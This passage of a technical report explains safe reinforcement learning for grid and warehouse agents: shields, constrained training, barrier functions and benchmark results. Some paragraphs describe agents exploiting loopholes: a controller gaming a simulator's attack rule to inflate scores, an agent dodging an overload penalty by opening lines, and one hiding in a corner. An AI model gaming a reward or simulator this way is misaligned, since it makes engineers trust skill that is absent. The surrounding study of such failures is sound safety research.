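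Control rooms have continued to lose these tools. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, analysed 521 such events that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) still lists situational awareness, operators' grasp of what is happening on the grid, among its main concerns.

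### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to give the policy a memory by using a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. The network can learn, for example, that a worker who walked behind a rack is probably still there. This method needs no model of the warehouse, but engineers cannot easily tell what the network has stored, and the method does not guarantee safety during or after training.

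An explicit belief is easier to inspect, but someone has to supply the probabilities, such as the 2% and 10% in the aisle example. It is also hard to compute with. A POMDP has infinitely many possible beliefs, and no algorithm can find the best policy in every case, even with a complete model. In experiments by Carr and colleagues, telling agents which states were possible helped them learn faster but did not stop them from making unsafe choices.

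Wider safety margins require neither memory nor probabilities. A robot can slow down at every crossing, and a grid agent can keep ρ below 0.97 if its meters may be wrong by 3%. But margins restrict operation even when the information is correct. If slowing down adds five seconds to each of 10,000 crossings a day, the fleet loses nearly 14 hours of robot time daily. Margins also work only when the size of the error is roughly known. A 3% margin doesn't protect against a wrong switch status, and no practical margin would have prevented a failure at 44% of a line's limit.

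More sensors directly improve the information an agent acts on. When Carr and colleagues let their agents see everything, the same learning method quickly found the best policy in all six test tasks. In the aisle, a second sensor whose misses are independent of the first's would reduce the number of undetected people from 20 a day to two. It would need to be mounted off the robot, such as on the ceiling, because two sensors on the same robot share a blind spot.

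Better sensing can also lead a reward-maximising agent to take more risk. With the earlier penalty of 1,000 for hitting someone, a 0.20% chance of a collision reduces expected reward by up to 2 points. This is more than the short aisle's advantage of 0.49, so the robot takes the corridor. A second sensor lowers the chance to about 0.02% and the expected loss to 0.2, so the robot takes the aisle, where the two people a day who still go undetected are in its path.

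Asking a person suits decisions that are rare and can wait. A call to the neighbouring coordinator settled the status of the line in southern Ohio, but an earlier wrong answer had delayed this by 20 minutes. That afternoon, a tree-trimming crew saw one of FirstEnergy's lines fail and reported the wrong line. In the warehouse, asking staff to check every crossing where the sensor reported nothing would mean 9,820 requests a day to find 20 people, and staff would soon stop looking carefully.

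Slowing down seems the best first step in the aisle, because a robot moving slowly enough to stop in time is safe whether or not anyone is there. Extra sensors can then reduce how often it has to slow down.

### Shields for an agent that cannot see everything

The same reasoning, that an action should be safe whichever state is the true one, can be used to check an agent's actions automatically. A *shield* is software that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. Carr and colleagues designed one that uses the *belief support*, the set of all states with a probability above zero, regardless of how probable each state is.

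After each action and observation, the software works out which states are still possible. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still avoid every forbidden state and eventually reach the goal from the resulting set of possible states. Requiring that the goal stay reachable keeps the agent out of dead ends. If the software only had to avoid forbidden states, it might leave the agent with no permitted action.

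In the aisle example, the aisle may still be empty or occupied after a silent reading. The shield blocks crossing at full speed because that would be unsafe if the aisle were occupied. More silent readings do not help, because an imperfect sensor never brings the probability of a person being there down to exactly zero, and the shield treats 0.20% the same as 50%. The robot can proceed only if it does something safe in both states, such as crossing slowly, or finds a way to rule out a person completely.

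If an engineer left the sensor's misses out of the model to avoid this, the shield would let the robot through after a single reading that detected nothing. The proof would still be valid for the model, but it would not apply to the warehouse the 20 times a day that the sensor misses something.

The guarantee requires a list of every possible transition, but not their probabilities. The agent is still guaranteed to avoid forbidden states if the list includes transitions that never occur, but it may not avoid them if the list omits a real one. The agent is guaranteed to reach its goal only if the list is exact and the agent keeps trying every permitted action. Even then, there is no limit on how long this takes, which matters to a company with orders to deliver.

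Carr and colleagues tested the method on six small simulated tasks, such as avoiding patrolling robots, finding a way through a maze of traps and managing a rover's battery. Without a shield, one common learning algorithm broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 episodes during training and committed 1,023 violations afterwards. With the shield, it committed none in either phase. When the researchers switched the shield off abruptly, the agent committed 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. Phasing the shield out reduced these to 27 and 5. A few violations may be acceptable where they are merely inconvenient, but the shield has to stay on where people could be hurt.

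The shield often helped the agents learn too. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it, so more of its training episodes ended with a reward to learn from. In the task with patrolling robots, one unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner where it couldn't be caught, which meant it would never reach its goal.

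In another task, an agent with a short range of vision had to reach a door while evading a faster robot. The shield made little difference to the reward, partly because the collisions it prevented were very unlikely. The agent could also use a turn to scan the whole area instead of moving. At one point, the shield blocked two of its moves, and the agent scanned, which narrowed down where the other robot might be. A warehouse robot could similarly pause for a few seconds to request a view from a ceiling camera.

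These tasks were tiny compared with a real site. Three of them had 270, 331 and 4,232 states, and the researchers computed every shield within a few minutes. A set of n states has 2^n − 1 possible belief supports, so listing them all soon becomes impractical when a model tracks many people and robots separately. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) is about building such shields from smaller parts.

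More recent work does not require an exactly known model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use recorded data to calculate, for each unknown probability, a range that contains the true value with high confidence. Their shield assumes the worst value in each range. An engineer sets the accepted probability of a violation, and any risk the shield allows now reduces the risk it can allow later.

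If a robot has made 1,000 crossings without a collision, the true collision rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 crossings a day, that could mean up to 30 collisions daily. A shield based on the observed rate of zero would permit far too much, and in experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields built on single best estimates could violate the safety limit. With more data, the ranges narrow and the worst-case shield permits more actions.

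This method allows for unknown probabilities but assumes the shield can see every part of the state that matters for safety. Carr and colleagues' method allows for hidden states but requires every possible transition to be known. Neither requirement is met in an aisle with people behind the racks, because the shield can't see them or know every way they might move.

### When someone falsifies the measurements

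An attacker may alter measurements so that a dangerous situation looks normal, or a normal one looks dangerous. State estimation can detect a single false reading as it would a faulty meter, because the reading conflicts with the others. It offers much less protection against several false readings that agree with one another. A false observation can also make a belief-based shield remove the true state from its set of possible states, and the shield's guarantee then no longer applies.

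Protecting the network is the first defence. MRO oversees grid reliability in the middle of North America, and its *2026 Regional Risk Assessment* notes that some attackers now use methods that installed security software does not detect. The assessment treats existing standards, which require several layers of protection, as a foundation and calls for closer monitoring inside companies' networks and better detection of intruders on control systems.

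The agent's designers can also have the software verify that each message comes from the device it names, and compare each reading with one from a source that uses entirely separate equipment. In 2003, for example, the neighbouring company's instruments at its end of the shared line recorded the trip that FirstEnergy's alarms had missed. If the readings differ widely, the software should hand control to the fallback. In a warehouse, the protective stop should depend on sensors mounted on the robot, so that a false position sent over the network cannot prevent the robot from stopping.

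## Training an agent to respect constraints

Even an agent with perfect measurements will exceed a limit if doing so earns more reward. Training methods differ in how they penalize violations, whether the limit holds while the agent is still learning, and whether it holds on every run or only on average.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose a line is at ρ = 1.10, and bringing it back to 1 takes 60 megawatts of redispatch at 40 euros per megawatt-hour. That costs 2,400 euros an hour, or 200 euros per five-minute step. The designer sets the penalty for each step at w × (ρ − 1), with w = 1,000. The penalty for leaving the line overloaded is then 100 per step, half the cost of redispatch, so the agent leaves it overloaded.

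Raising w to 3,000 raises the penalty for this overload to 300, which makes redispatch the better choice. But if a line at ρ = 1.05 needs the same redispatch, the penalty is only 150 and the agent accepts the overload. If the cost of redispatch doubles, the agent accepts overloads up to about ρ = 1.13. How much overload it accepts therefore depends on the penalty relative to all the other costs.

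A huge weight makes it harder for the agent to learn which redispatch plans are better. With w = 1,000,000, one step at ρ = 1.10 adds a penalty of 100,000, while good and bad plans differ by only a few hundred euros. The agent can also avoid the penalty by opening the overloaded line, which shifts the problem to neighbouring lines.

Adding more terms to the reward does not reliably help. Zetto and colleagues compared six reward functions for an agent that searches ahead through sequences of switching actions. The agent kept a 14-substation grid running for an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps with a two-valued reward for survival, but only 4,484 with a reward that combined several objectives. However, rewarding survival alone gives the agent no reason to prefer a grid with spare capacity to one on the edge of overload.

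Loopholes can also lie in the simulator. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid controller that deliberately keeps one line disconnected in each of three regions, because the simulator cancels any attack on a region where an attackable line is already out of service. Over 764 test runs, opening those lines cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. The researchers designed this trick and disclosed it. A learning agent could find the same loophole by trial and error, and its high score would look like skill, even though a real storm can still hit a region where a line is already disconnected.

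### Constrained decision processes and the Lagrangian method

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps costs separate from the reward. It adds to the ordinary process one or more cost functions c_i(s, a), each with a limit d_i. The agent then looks for the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_i(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t c_i(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d_i for every i.

The designer can now state each limit in its own units, such as minutes of delay, and no longer has to guess a weight. The *Lagrangian method* finds the weight during training. It gives each constraint a multiplier λ_i, which is never negative, and combines everything into one objective:

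L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ_i λ_i (J_i(π) − d_i).

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its reward and costs.
2. Adjust the policy to increase L, keeping the multipliers fixed.
3. Update each multiplier to max(0, λ_i + η (J_i − d_i)), where η sets the size of the step.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) derives the multiplier's gradient as the difference between expected cost and the limit. The multiplier therefore rises while the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit.

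Suppose a warehouse agent can choose between two ways of routing robots. Fast routing completes 100 order-lines an hour but leaves each robot blocked for 4 minutes a day. Cautious routing completes 80 order-lines an hour and blocks no robots. The limit on blocked time is 1 minute a day per robot, and η = 0.8.

| λ | L for fast routing | L for cautious routing | Choice | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
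| 0 | 100 | 80 | Fast | 2.4 |
| 2.4 | 92.8 | 82.4 | Fast | 4.8 |
| 4.8 | 85.6 | 84.8 | Fast | 7.2 |
| 7.2 | 78.4 | 87.2 | Cautious | 6.4 |
| 6.4 | 80.8 | 86.4 | Cautious | 5.6 |
| 5.6 | 83.2 | 85.6 | Cautious | 4.8 |

The multiplier then returns to 4.8, and the last four rows repeat forever. Each cycle has one round of fast routing and three of cautious routing, so robots are blocked for exactly 1 minute a day on average. Neither routing method produces that figure alone. An engineer who stops training at the wrong moment will install fast routing, which blocks robots for four times the limit.

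Real training can move between many more policies, but *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists this kind of oscillation as a known weakness of the basic method. Most existing proofs cover an average over the policies tried during training. Both of these 2026 papers aim for *last-iterate* guarantees, which apply to the final policy, the one a company would install. The warehouse could also use the average directly, by choosing fast routing at random on a quarter of days. That would yield 85 order-lines an hour and meet the limit, which is reasonable when the harm is a few minutes of waiting.

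In the same cycle, the four rounds differ from the limit by +3, −1, −1 and −1 minutes. Their sum, the *soft violation*, is zero even though one round exceeds the limit. The *hard violation* counts only the excesses, so it grows by 3 minutes every cycle and reaches 750 after 250 cycles. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that a method's hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when its soft violation is zero. Readers of a "zero violation" claim therefore need to know which measure it uses.

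### What an average constraint permits

An average over episodes can hide a long overload in a single episode, just as an average over time can hide a brief one. Suppose one policy overloads a line for one step in every episode, and another overloads it for 100 steps in one episode out of 100. Both average one overloaded step per episode, so a limit of one step permits both. But 100 steps is more than eight hours, and the line would be disconnected long before the overload ended.

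Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, an overload a day ahead (288 steps) counts for about 5.5% of an overload now. With γ = 0.9, an overload only four hours ahead counts for 0.6%. Long-run limits need a discount factor very close to 1 or an undiscounted sum over the episode.

Designers can make the method more effective by choosing the cost function carefully. Suppose the cost is 1 if any overload in the episode lasts longer than two steps, and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The expected cost is then the probability of a long overload, which is 0 for the policy with brief overloads and 1% for the other. A limit of 0.1% rules out the dangerous policy but makes training harder, because at that rate a long overload occurs only once in a thousand episodes.

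### Constrained training on simulated grids

RL2Grid, a 2025 benchmark, was the first to test constrained training on grid topology. An MIT-led team built it with the grid companies RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz. It uses simulated grids with 14, 36 and 118 substations, and the agent either changes the topology or adjusts generators, storage and renewable output. An episode lasts a month, or about 8,000 five-minute steps. Topology tasks have up to five levels, with 50 to more than 73,000 available actions, and some add maintenance, unannounced line failures or batteries. The score is the *survival rate*, the fraction of the month that the grid keeps running.

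Each topology task also has two constrained versions:

- *Load shedding and islanding.* The cost is 1 for every step in which generation falls short of demand, plus 1 if part of the grid has become separated from the rest. The limit is zero.
- *Line overload.* At each step, the cost is the number of overloaded lines plus the number that the simulator has disconnected because of overload. The limit applies to the total over the episode.

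The Lagrangian method is poorly suited to the zero limit on load shedding. No load may be shed at any moment, but the benchmark limits the total instead so that existing algorithms can handle the constraint. Since the cost cannot be negative, the basic update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. The episode also ends at the first violation, so the agent learns little about how close it came to shedding load on days when nothing went wrong. The overload cost does not count lines that the agent itself disconnects.

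The main tests used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They covered PPO alone and PPO with two simple rules. The idle rule lets the agent act only when at least one line reaches 95% of its limit. When every line is below that level, the recovery rule returns substations to their original arrangement, one at a time. The table gives survival rates at the easiest level, with 50 actions.

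| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, line failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the small grid, one hand-written rule made a mediocre agent nearly perfect. The same rule raised the score of another algorithm, DQN, from 0.07 to 0.86. On the most complicated grid, the best PPO agent kept the power on for only about eight days of the month, even though it had just 50 actions to choose from. Adjusting generators was no easier for PPO, which kept the power on for 8% to 25% of the month across the four grids.

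The researchers tested the Lagrangian version of PPO only on the 14-substation grid. The Lagrangian agents kept the grid running for less time than ordinary PPO, often exceeded their limits, and caused more severe overloads than agents trained without constraints. The researchers suspect that the constrained problem is harder to optimise, and an agent that never learns to run the grid will overload lines whatever its objective. Training runs stopped after 48 hours, so longer runs or better settings might have narrowed the gap.

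### Where scores stand in 2026

The benchmark's successor, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), divides each grid among several agents and does not reverse that result. On two years of test data for the 14-substation grid, three agents trained with a multi-agent form of PPO reached a survival rate of 0.79, compared with 0.38 for a single PPO agent that saw the whole grid and 0.18 for doing nothing. The Lagrangian version of the three-agent team scored 0.19 under the load-shedding constraint, about as well as doing nothing, and 0.04 under the overload constraint. The Lagrangian version of the single agent scored 0.04 and 0.01, respectively.

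Marchesini and colleagues call the constrained agents' compliance promising, but it may be partly due to the grid failing early. The overload limit is a total of 50 per episode. If the grid fails after 4% of an 8,064-step episode, the agent has had only about 320 steps to reach that limit. A limit on overloads per step survived would remove this advantage.

The idle rule also stopped working when the three agents used it. Survival in training fell from about 0.84 to 0.20, apparently because the rule took away chances to practise coordinated switching. A rule that helps one training method can harm another, so engineers have to test each combination of rule and method.

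Other 2026 studies report much higher survival, under different conditions:

| Source | Grid and episode | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues | 14 substations, 28 days | Three PPO agents, topology | 79% of steps |
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 substations, 28 days | Search ahead with a neural network, topology | 98.4% of steps |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 118 substations, one week | One PPO agent, generators and storage | 67% of steps |
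| Krame Kadurha and colleagues | 118 substations, one week | Optimisation and simulation, topology and generators | 189 of 208 episodes completed |

Agents that represent the grid as a network of nodes also do well. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026), the best such agent completed 96.7% of held-out episodes.

Keeping the small grid running is close to solved, and controllers are close to lasting a week on the 118-substation grid. The controller that came closest on the larger grid has no learned decision rule. It generates candidate actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding learned parts in three places and found no detectable benefit. A policy trained to choose actions directly performed worse after training than before. Topology remains the hard part for learning. The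 multi-agent PPO team survived almost none of the week on the 118-substation grid when switching was its only action. With all 73,357 actions available, the method in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* offered a better trade-off than PPO but still fell short of a specialised topology controller.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a constrained method that turns voltage and line limits into smooth costs, so that the agent gets more information than "allowed" or "forbidden". A language model then suggests better switching actions for some of the agent's stored experiences, and the simulator checks each suggestion before the agent learns from it. On the larger grids, with 36 and 118 substations, the agent survived longer and had lower safety costs than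 one trained with the same basic algorithm alone. The lower costs are useful evidence of progress, but smoothing a hard limit lets the agent trade it off against reward again.

### What newer methods guarantee

In the Lagrangian method, an update that raises the reward may increase risk, and the multiplier corrects this only afterwards. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, try to improve both in the same update. They rate each state x with a number s(x), which is 0 if the state meets every constraint and approaches 1 as violations get worse. The long-term risk F then satisfies

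F(x) = s(x) + γ (1 − s(x)) E[F(x′)],

where x′ is the next state. If a robot is safe now but will certainly have a serious collision in two steps, F is about γ², or 0.81 with γ = 0.9. The agent thus gets a warning before the violation. F is exactly zero only if the policy is certain never to violate a constraint from that state onwards.

Each update starts from two directions for changing the policy's parameters, one that increases reward fastest and one that reduces risk fastest. Suppose these are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which conflict because each has a component that opposes the other. Adding them gives (0, 1), which reduces risk but does nothing for reward. The new method first removes the opposing component from each, leaving (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), then combines them with weights of about 0.59 and 0.41. The result, roughly (0.29, 0.71), increases reward and reduces risk.

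Hao and colleagues prove that every such update raises the expected reward and lowers the expected risk, provided the directions are exact and the step is small enough. In practice the agent estimates both directions from samples, so the guarantee may not hold. The risk is an average over starting states, so it can fall overall while rising in a few of them. The theorem also requires only that the risk fall, so an update that lowers it from 10% to 9% satisfies the theorem even if 9% is still too high.

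The tests used four simulated robots that had to reach a goal safely. At the end of training, the new method violated constraints in 0.3% to 4.9% of episodes, compared with 3.3% to 48.5% for the Lagrangian version of PPO. It also earned more reward on all four robots. This is a large improvement, but even 0.3% would be far too high if the violations were collisions with people.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that aims to keep a robot safe while it learns. The algorithm maintains a set of plausible models of how the robot moves and chooses only behaviour that meets the constraints in all of them. As it collects data, the models' predictions become more similar and the robot can do more. The method worked in simulation and on real robot hardware. Its safety guarantee depends on mathematical conditions on how the system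 behaves, and a warehouse operator would need to check whether a floor with people on it satisfies them.

| Method | When the guarantee applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Lagrangian training | Over the whole of training | Usually the average over all policies tried |
| *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* | At the end | Reward and expected cost of the final policy |
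| *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* | Over the whole of training | Total violation, with no promise for any single episode |
| Hao and colleagues | At each update where reward and risk conflict | Expected risk falls, given exact directions and a small step |
| Vignola and colleagues | Throughout learning | Constraints hold with high probability, under stated conditions |

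None of these methods guarantees that an agent on a real site will never violate a constraint. Only the last one addresses whether a robot is safe while it is still learning, which is what people standing near it would care about.

### When training continues on live equipment

A company may want its agent to keep learning after installation, because no simulator matches its site exactly. *Safe exploration* is the attempt to let the agent try actions with uncertain outcomes without causing harm.

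A grid agent that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so if it picks 1% of them at random, it makes about three random choices a day. Some will do nothing, but others may weaken the grid for longer than one step. In the simulator that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used, a substation cannot switch again for three steps, so a mistake lasts at least 15 minutes. Marchesini and colleagues found that early random switching often left the grid in a state from which the agents could not recover. A simulator can start the next episode with a fresh grid, but operators cannot reset a real one that way.

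Another problem with Lagrangian training is that the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded its limit. In the warehouse example, the agent used fast routing for three rounds before it first switched to cautious routing, and it returned to fast routing in every later cycle. If the constraint limited collisions with people, the method would need collisions to learn from. With any limit above zero, each day without a collision would also lower the multiplier, and the agent would gradually take more risk until it hurt someone.

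Experiments on real robots show that better methods reduce unsafe events without eliminating them. *SEVI* (2026) describes a robot that learned to insert a USB connector over three separate three-hour sessions. The robot started from demonstrations and had a learned estimate of danger and a recovery behaviour. It still caused unsafe events during training, though 57.1% fewer than with SQRL, the comparison method. Damaging a connector during training is tolerable, but injuring a picker or blacking out a district is not, so warehouses and grid companies should confine exploration to simulators or isolated test equipment.

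Continued training also undermines the evidence for the agent's safety, since each update produces a policy that nobody has tested. It is safer to freeze the installed policy, record what happens, retrain a copy elsewhere and compare the two before replacing anything. The comparison has to cover many scenarios. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested an alternative setting for their controller on ten scenarios, it scored 16.5 points higher and passed their automatic check. Over 208 scenarios, the gain was only 0.78 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

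## Checking every action before it is carried out

None of the training methods rules out a bad decision on a live site, so engineers can place a check between the agent and the equipment. The agent proposes an action, and the check passes, blocks or changes it. The check can be a shield that engineers compute in advance, a control barrier function that adjusts a robot's movement as it drives, or a simulation of the proposed action's effects.

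### A shield computed as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game against the environment. The environment may make any move that a model permits, including the worst one for the agent. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whatever the environment does.

Suppose an aisle has four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4. Cell 1 is a dead end, and beside cell 2 there is a bay that fits a robot but not a forklift. The forklift starts to the right of the robot. In each turn the robot moves one cell or stays, and then the forklift does the same. They collide if they are ever in the same cell. Let (1, 3) mean that the robot is in cell 1 and the forklift in cell 3. The computation works backwards from the collisions:

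1. (1, 2) is lost. If the robot stays, the forklift can drive into it, and the robot has no way past.
2. (1, 3) is lost as well. If the robot stays, the forklift can move to cell 2, which gives (1, 2). If the robot moves to cell 2, the forklift can hit it there.
3. (1, 4) is not lost, because the robot can move to cell 2 and then into the bay. No other state is lost, so the computation stops.

The states that remain form the *winning region*. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot inside it.

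| Robot | Forklift | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | Cell 4 | Move to cell 2 |
| Cell 2 | Cell 4 | Stay, or enter the bay |
| Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Enter the bay |
| Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Move to cell 2 |
| Bay | Cell 4 | Stay, or move to cell 2 |
| Bay | Cell 1, 2 or 3 | Stay |

In the first row, the robot has to drive towards the forklift. Staying put may leave it trapped, even though a collision is at least three turns away, so "stop" would be the wrong fallback action here. The shield also does nothing to get the order delivered. If the forklift parks in cell 3, the robot waits in the bay indefinitely.

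Alshiekh and colleagues work through a similar problem with a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it may add 6 litres before it can close. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Grid switches can have the same kind of restriction. If a substation must wait three steps before switching again, a shield would have to check all three before allowing a switch.

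A shield can either provide a list of allowed actions before the agent chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. The first approach requires a learning algorithm that can work with such a list, while the second works with any agent, even one that has finished training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several replacements that engineers can choose from: a fixed action such as braking or doing nothing, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. The last option disturbs the agent's plan least, but the lowest-risk action seems better for a robot near people.

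Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation that could occur in the model, and that it blocks an action only when a violation could follow in some environment consistent with the model. Neither result applies once the real environment does something the model excludes. If the forklift can cover two cells in a turn, for example, it can hit a robot that the shield allowed to wait in cell 2.

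Pranger and Könighofer's tool took two seconds or less to compute the shields in their small examples. Real sites are much harder because two vehicles on a floor of 1,000 cells have about a million joint positions, and three have a billion. The tool has to list every state, which limits it to small problems. Someone also has to write the model in a specialist language, except for one family of toy environments where the tool generates it.

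### Control barrier functions

Dividing a floor into cells discards detail that matters for a moving robot, such as its exact speed. A *control barrier function* h measures how far the robot is from violating a constraint, for example its distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. The robot is within the constraint while h ≥ 0. The filter in Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, enforces the condition

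dh/dt + α h ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The distance may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left, so the robot has to slow down as it approaches. A robot that starts with h ≥ 0 and always meets the condition never crosses the limit. When the agent proposes a movement u_raw, the filter looks for the movement u that minimises ‖u − u_raw‖² while meeting the condition. It therefore changes the agent's choice as little as possible.

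For a robot driving straight at a rack, dh/dt = −v, where h is its distance from the rack and v is its speed, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may travel at 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away. If the agent proposes 2 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, the filter reduces the speed to 1 metre per second.

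This version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose it takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From 2 metres per second, it needs

2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres

to stop. With α = 2, the condition would still permit full speed at a distance of 1 metre, and the robot would hit the rack. The constant has to suit the brakes.

A person may also be walking towards the robot. At 1.6 metres per second, the person covers another 1.9 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the robot has to start reacting when they are about 3.3 metres apart. With these figures, Negri's speed limit of 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person would take effect too late by itself, because a robot travelling at full speed just outside that zone could not stop before the two met. Negri's separate requirement to keep the braking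 distance clear would have to allow for the person's movement as well as the robot's.

For robots that control their acceleration, Gadipudi and colleagues apply the same idea twice. They define ψ = dh/dt + α₁h and require dψ/dt + α₂ψ ≥ 0. A robot coasting towards an obstacle may reach a state in which no acceleration it can produce meets this condition. They let the filter break the condition at a penalty so that it still returns an answer. The hard guarantee therefore applies only to simpler robots that set their speed directly, and a buyer should ask which version a product uses.

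### Simulating the proposed action

Switching actions on a grid have no intermediate values, so a filter can't scale them down the way it can reduce a robot's speed. Control software can instead simulate a proposed action and reject it if any line would exceed its limit. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) combines a one-step version of this check with a learned policy and claims that safety becomes a "runtime invariant", a property that holds at every moment regardless of how good the policy is.

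Malik tested the claim by disconnecting lines on a simulated grid of 14 substations. The "flat" policy chooses switching actions directly, while the "hierarchical" one separates longer-term decisions from their execution. The table gives averages over 20 episodes of at most 200 steps.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak ρ | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
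| Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The average peak of 1.14 means that lines still exceeded their limits with the shield on, so the shield did not guarantee safety at every step. However, the flat policy survived about three times as long with the shield as without it.

The shield's design explains the overloads. According to Malik's appendix, the agent can only do nothing or switch off a single line, and the shield replaces every blocked action with "do nothing". In the earlier example of three lines carrying 240 megawatts, losing one leaves the other two at ρ = 1.2. The shield would block the agent from switching off another, but doing nothing leaves the overload in place. Moving 40 megawatts of generation elsewhere would bring both lines back to their limits, but the agent can't do that.

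The check also covers only the next step. An action can pass because every line will be within its limit five minutes later, even if rising demand will overload one in half an hour and no remedy will be left by then. For the robot in the dead end, standing still would likewise have passed a one-step check twice before every option became unsafe.

The hierarchical policy performed much better, but the shield probably explains little of the improvement, since it blocked only one action in every four episodes. Malik did not report this stress test for the hierarchical policy without a shield, or for a controller that always does nothing. Given the restricted set of actions, a policy that rarely acts would also have few actions blocked. The results on a larger grid don't show what caused the improvement either. The unshielded flat policy survived all 200 steps there with an average peak of 0.88,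 compared with 0.87 for the full system, apparently over only five episodes. An episode of 200 five-minute steps covers less than 17 hours, whereas RL2Grid's episodes last a month. Malik's text still contains an instruction to replace the figures with the real charts, so it is best read as a draft.

A stronger check would test the fallback as well as the proposed action, include redispatch among the possible replacements, and apply the N-1 rule by simulating the loss of each component after the action. On a grid with 200 lines, each candidate action would need 201 simulations. At 10 milliseconds per simulation, checking one candidate would take about two seconds, but comparing 200 would take nearly seven minutes, longer than the five-minute step. Engineers would have to shorten the list of candidates first or run simulations in parallel.

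How far ahead a check needs to look depends on how long the agent is committed to its choice. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the agent picks either a safe road or a risky one with higher reward, and has to follow it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. No episodes were unsafe when the lookahead was 100 steps or more.

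### Shields that accept some risk

Alshiekh and colleagues' shields block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a site where every action carries some risk, this may leave the agent with almost no actions to choose from. *Probabilistic shields* are designed instead to keep the total chance of a violation below a set limit.

Limiting the risk of each action separately may not keep the risk of a whole episode within the same limit, because small risks add up over many actions. Brorholt and colleagues' shield considers only the risk from the current state onwards, not the risks the agent has already taken. In their task of avoiding another aircraft, 8.3% of episodes with the final policy were unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5%. Often no action met the threshold, and the shield then allowed any action whose risk was within one percentage point of the safest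 action's.

Keeping account of past risk helps, but it is harder to account for what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise. Suppose a robot is sent to aisle A or aisle B with equal probability. Crossing quickly carries a 2% risk in either aisle, crossing slowly carries none, and the overall limit is 1%. An agent that hurries in only one aisle meets the limit, but one that hurries in both has a risk of 2%. When the agent proposes to hurry in A, the shield has no information about whether it would also have hurried in B. If the shield allows hurrying in both aisles, the overall risk can exceed the limit. If it blocks hurrying in A, it interferes unnecessarily with an agent that hurries only there.

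Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. For any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are situations where no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe agent alone. With a limit of zero, the original kind of shield does both.

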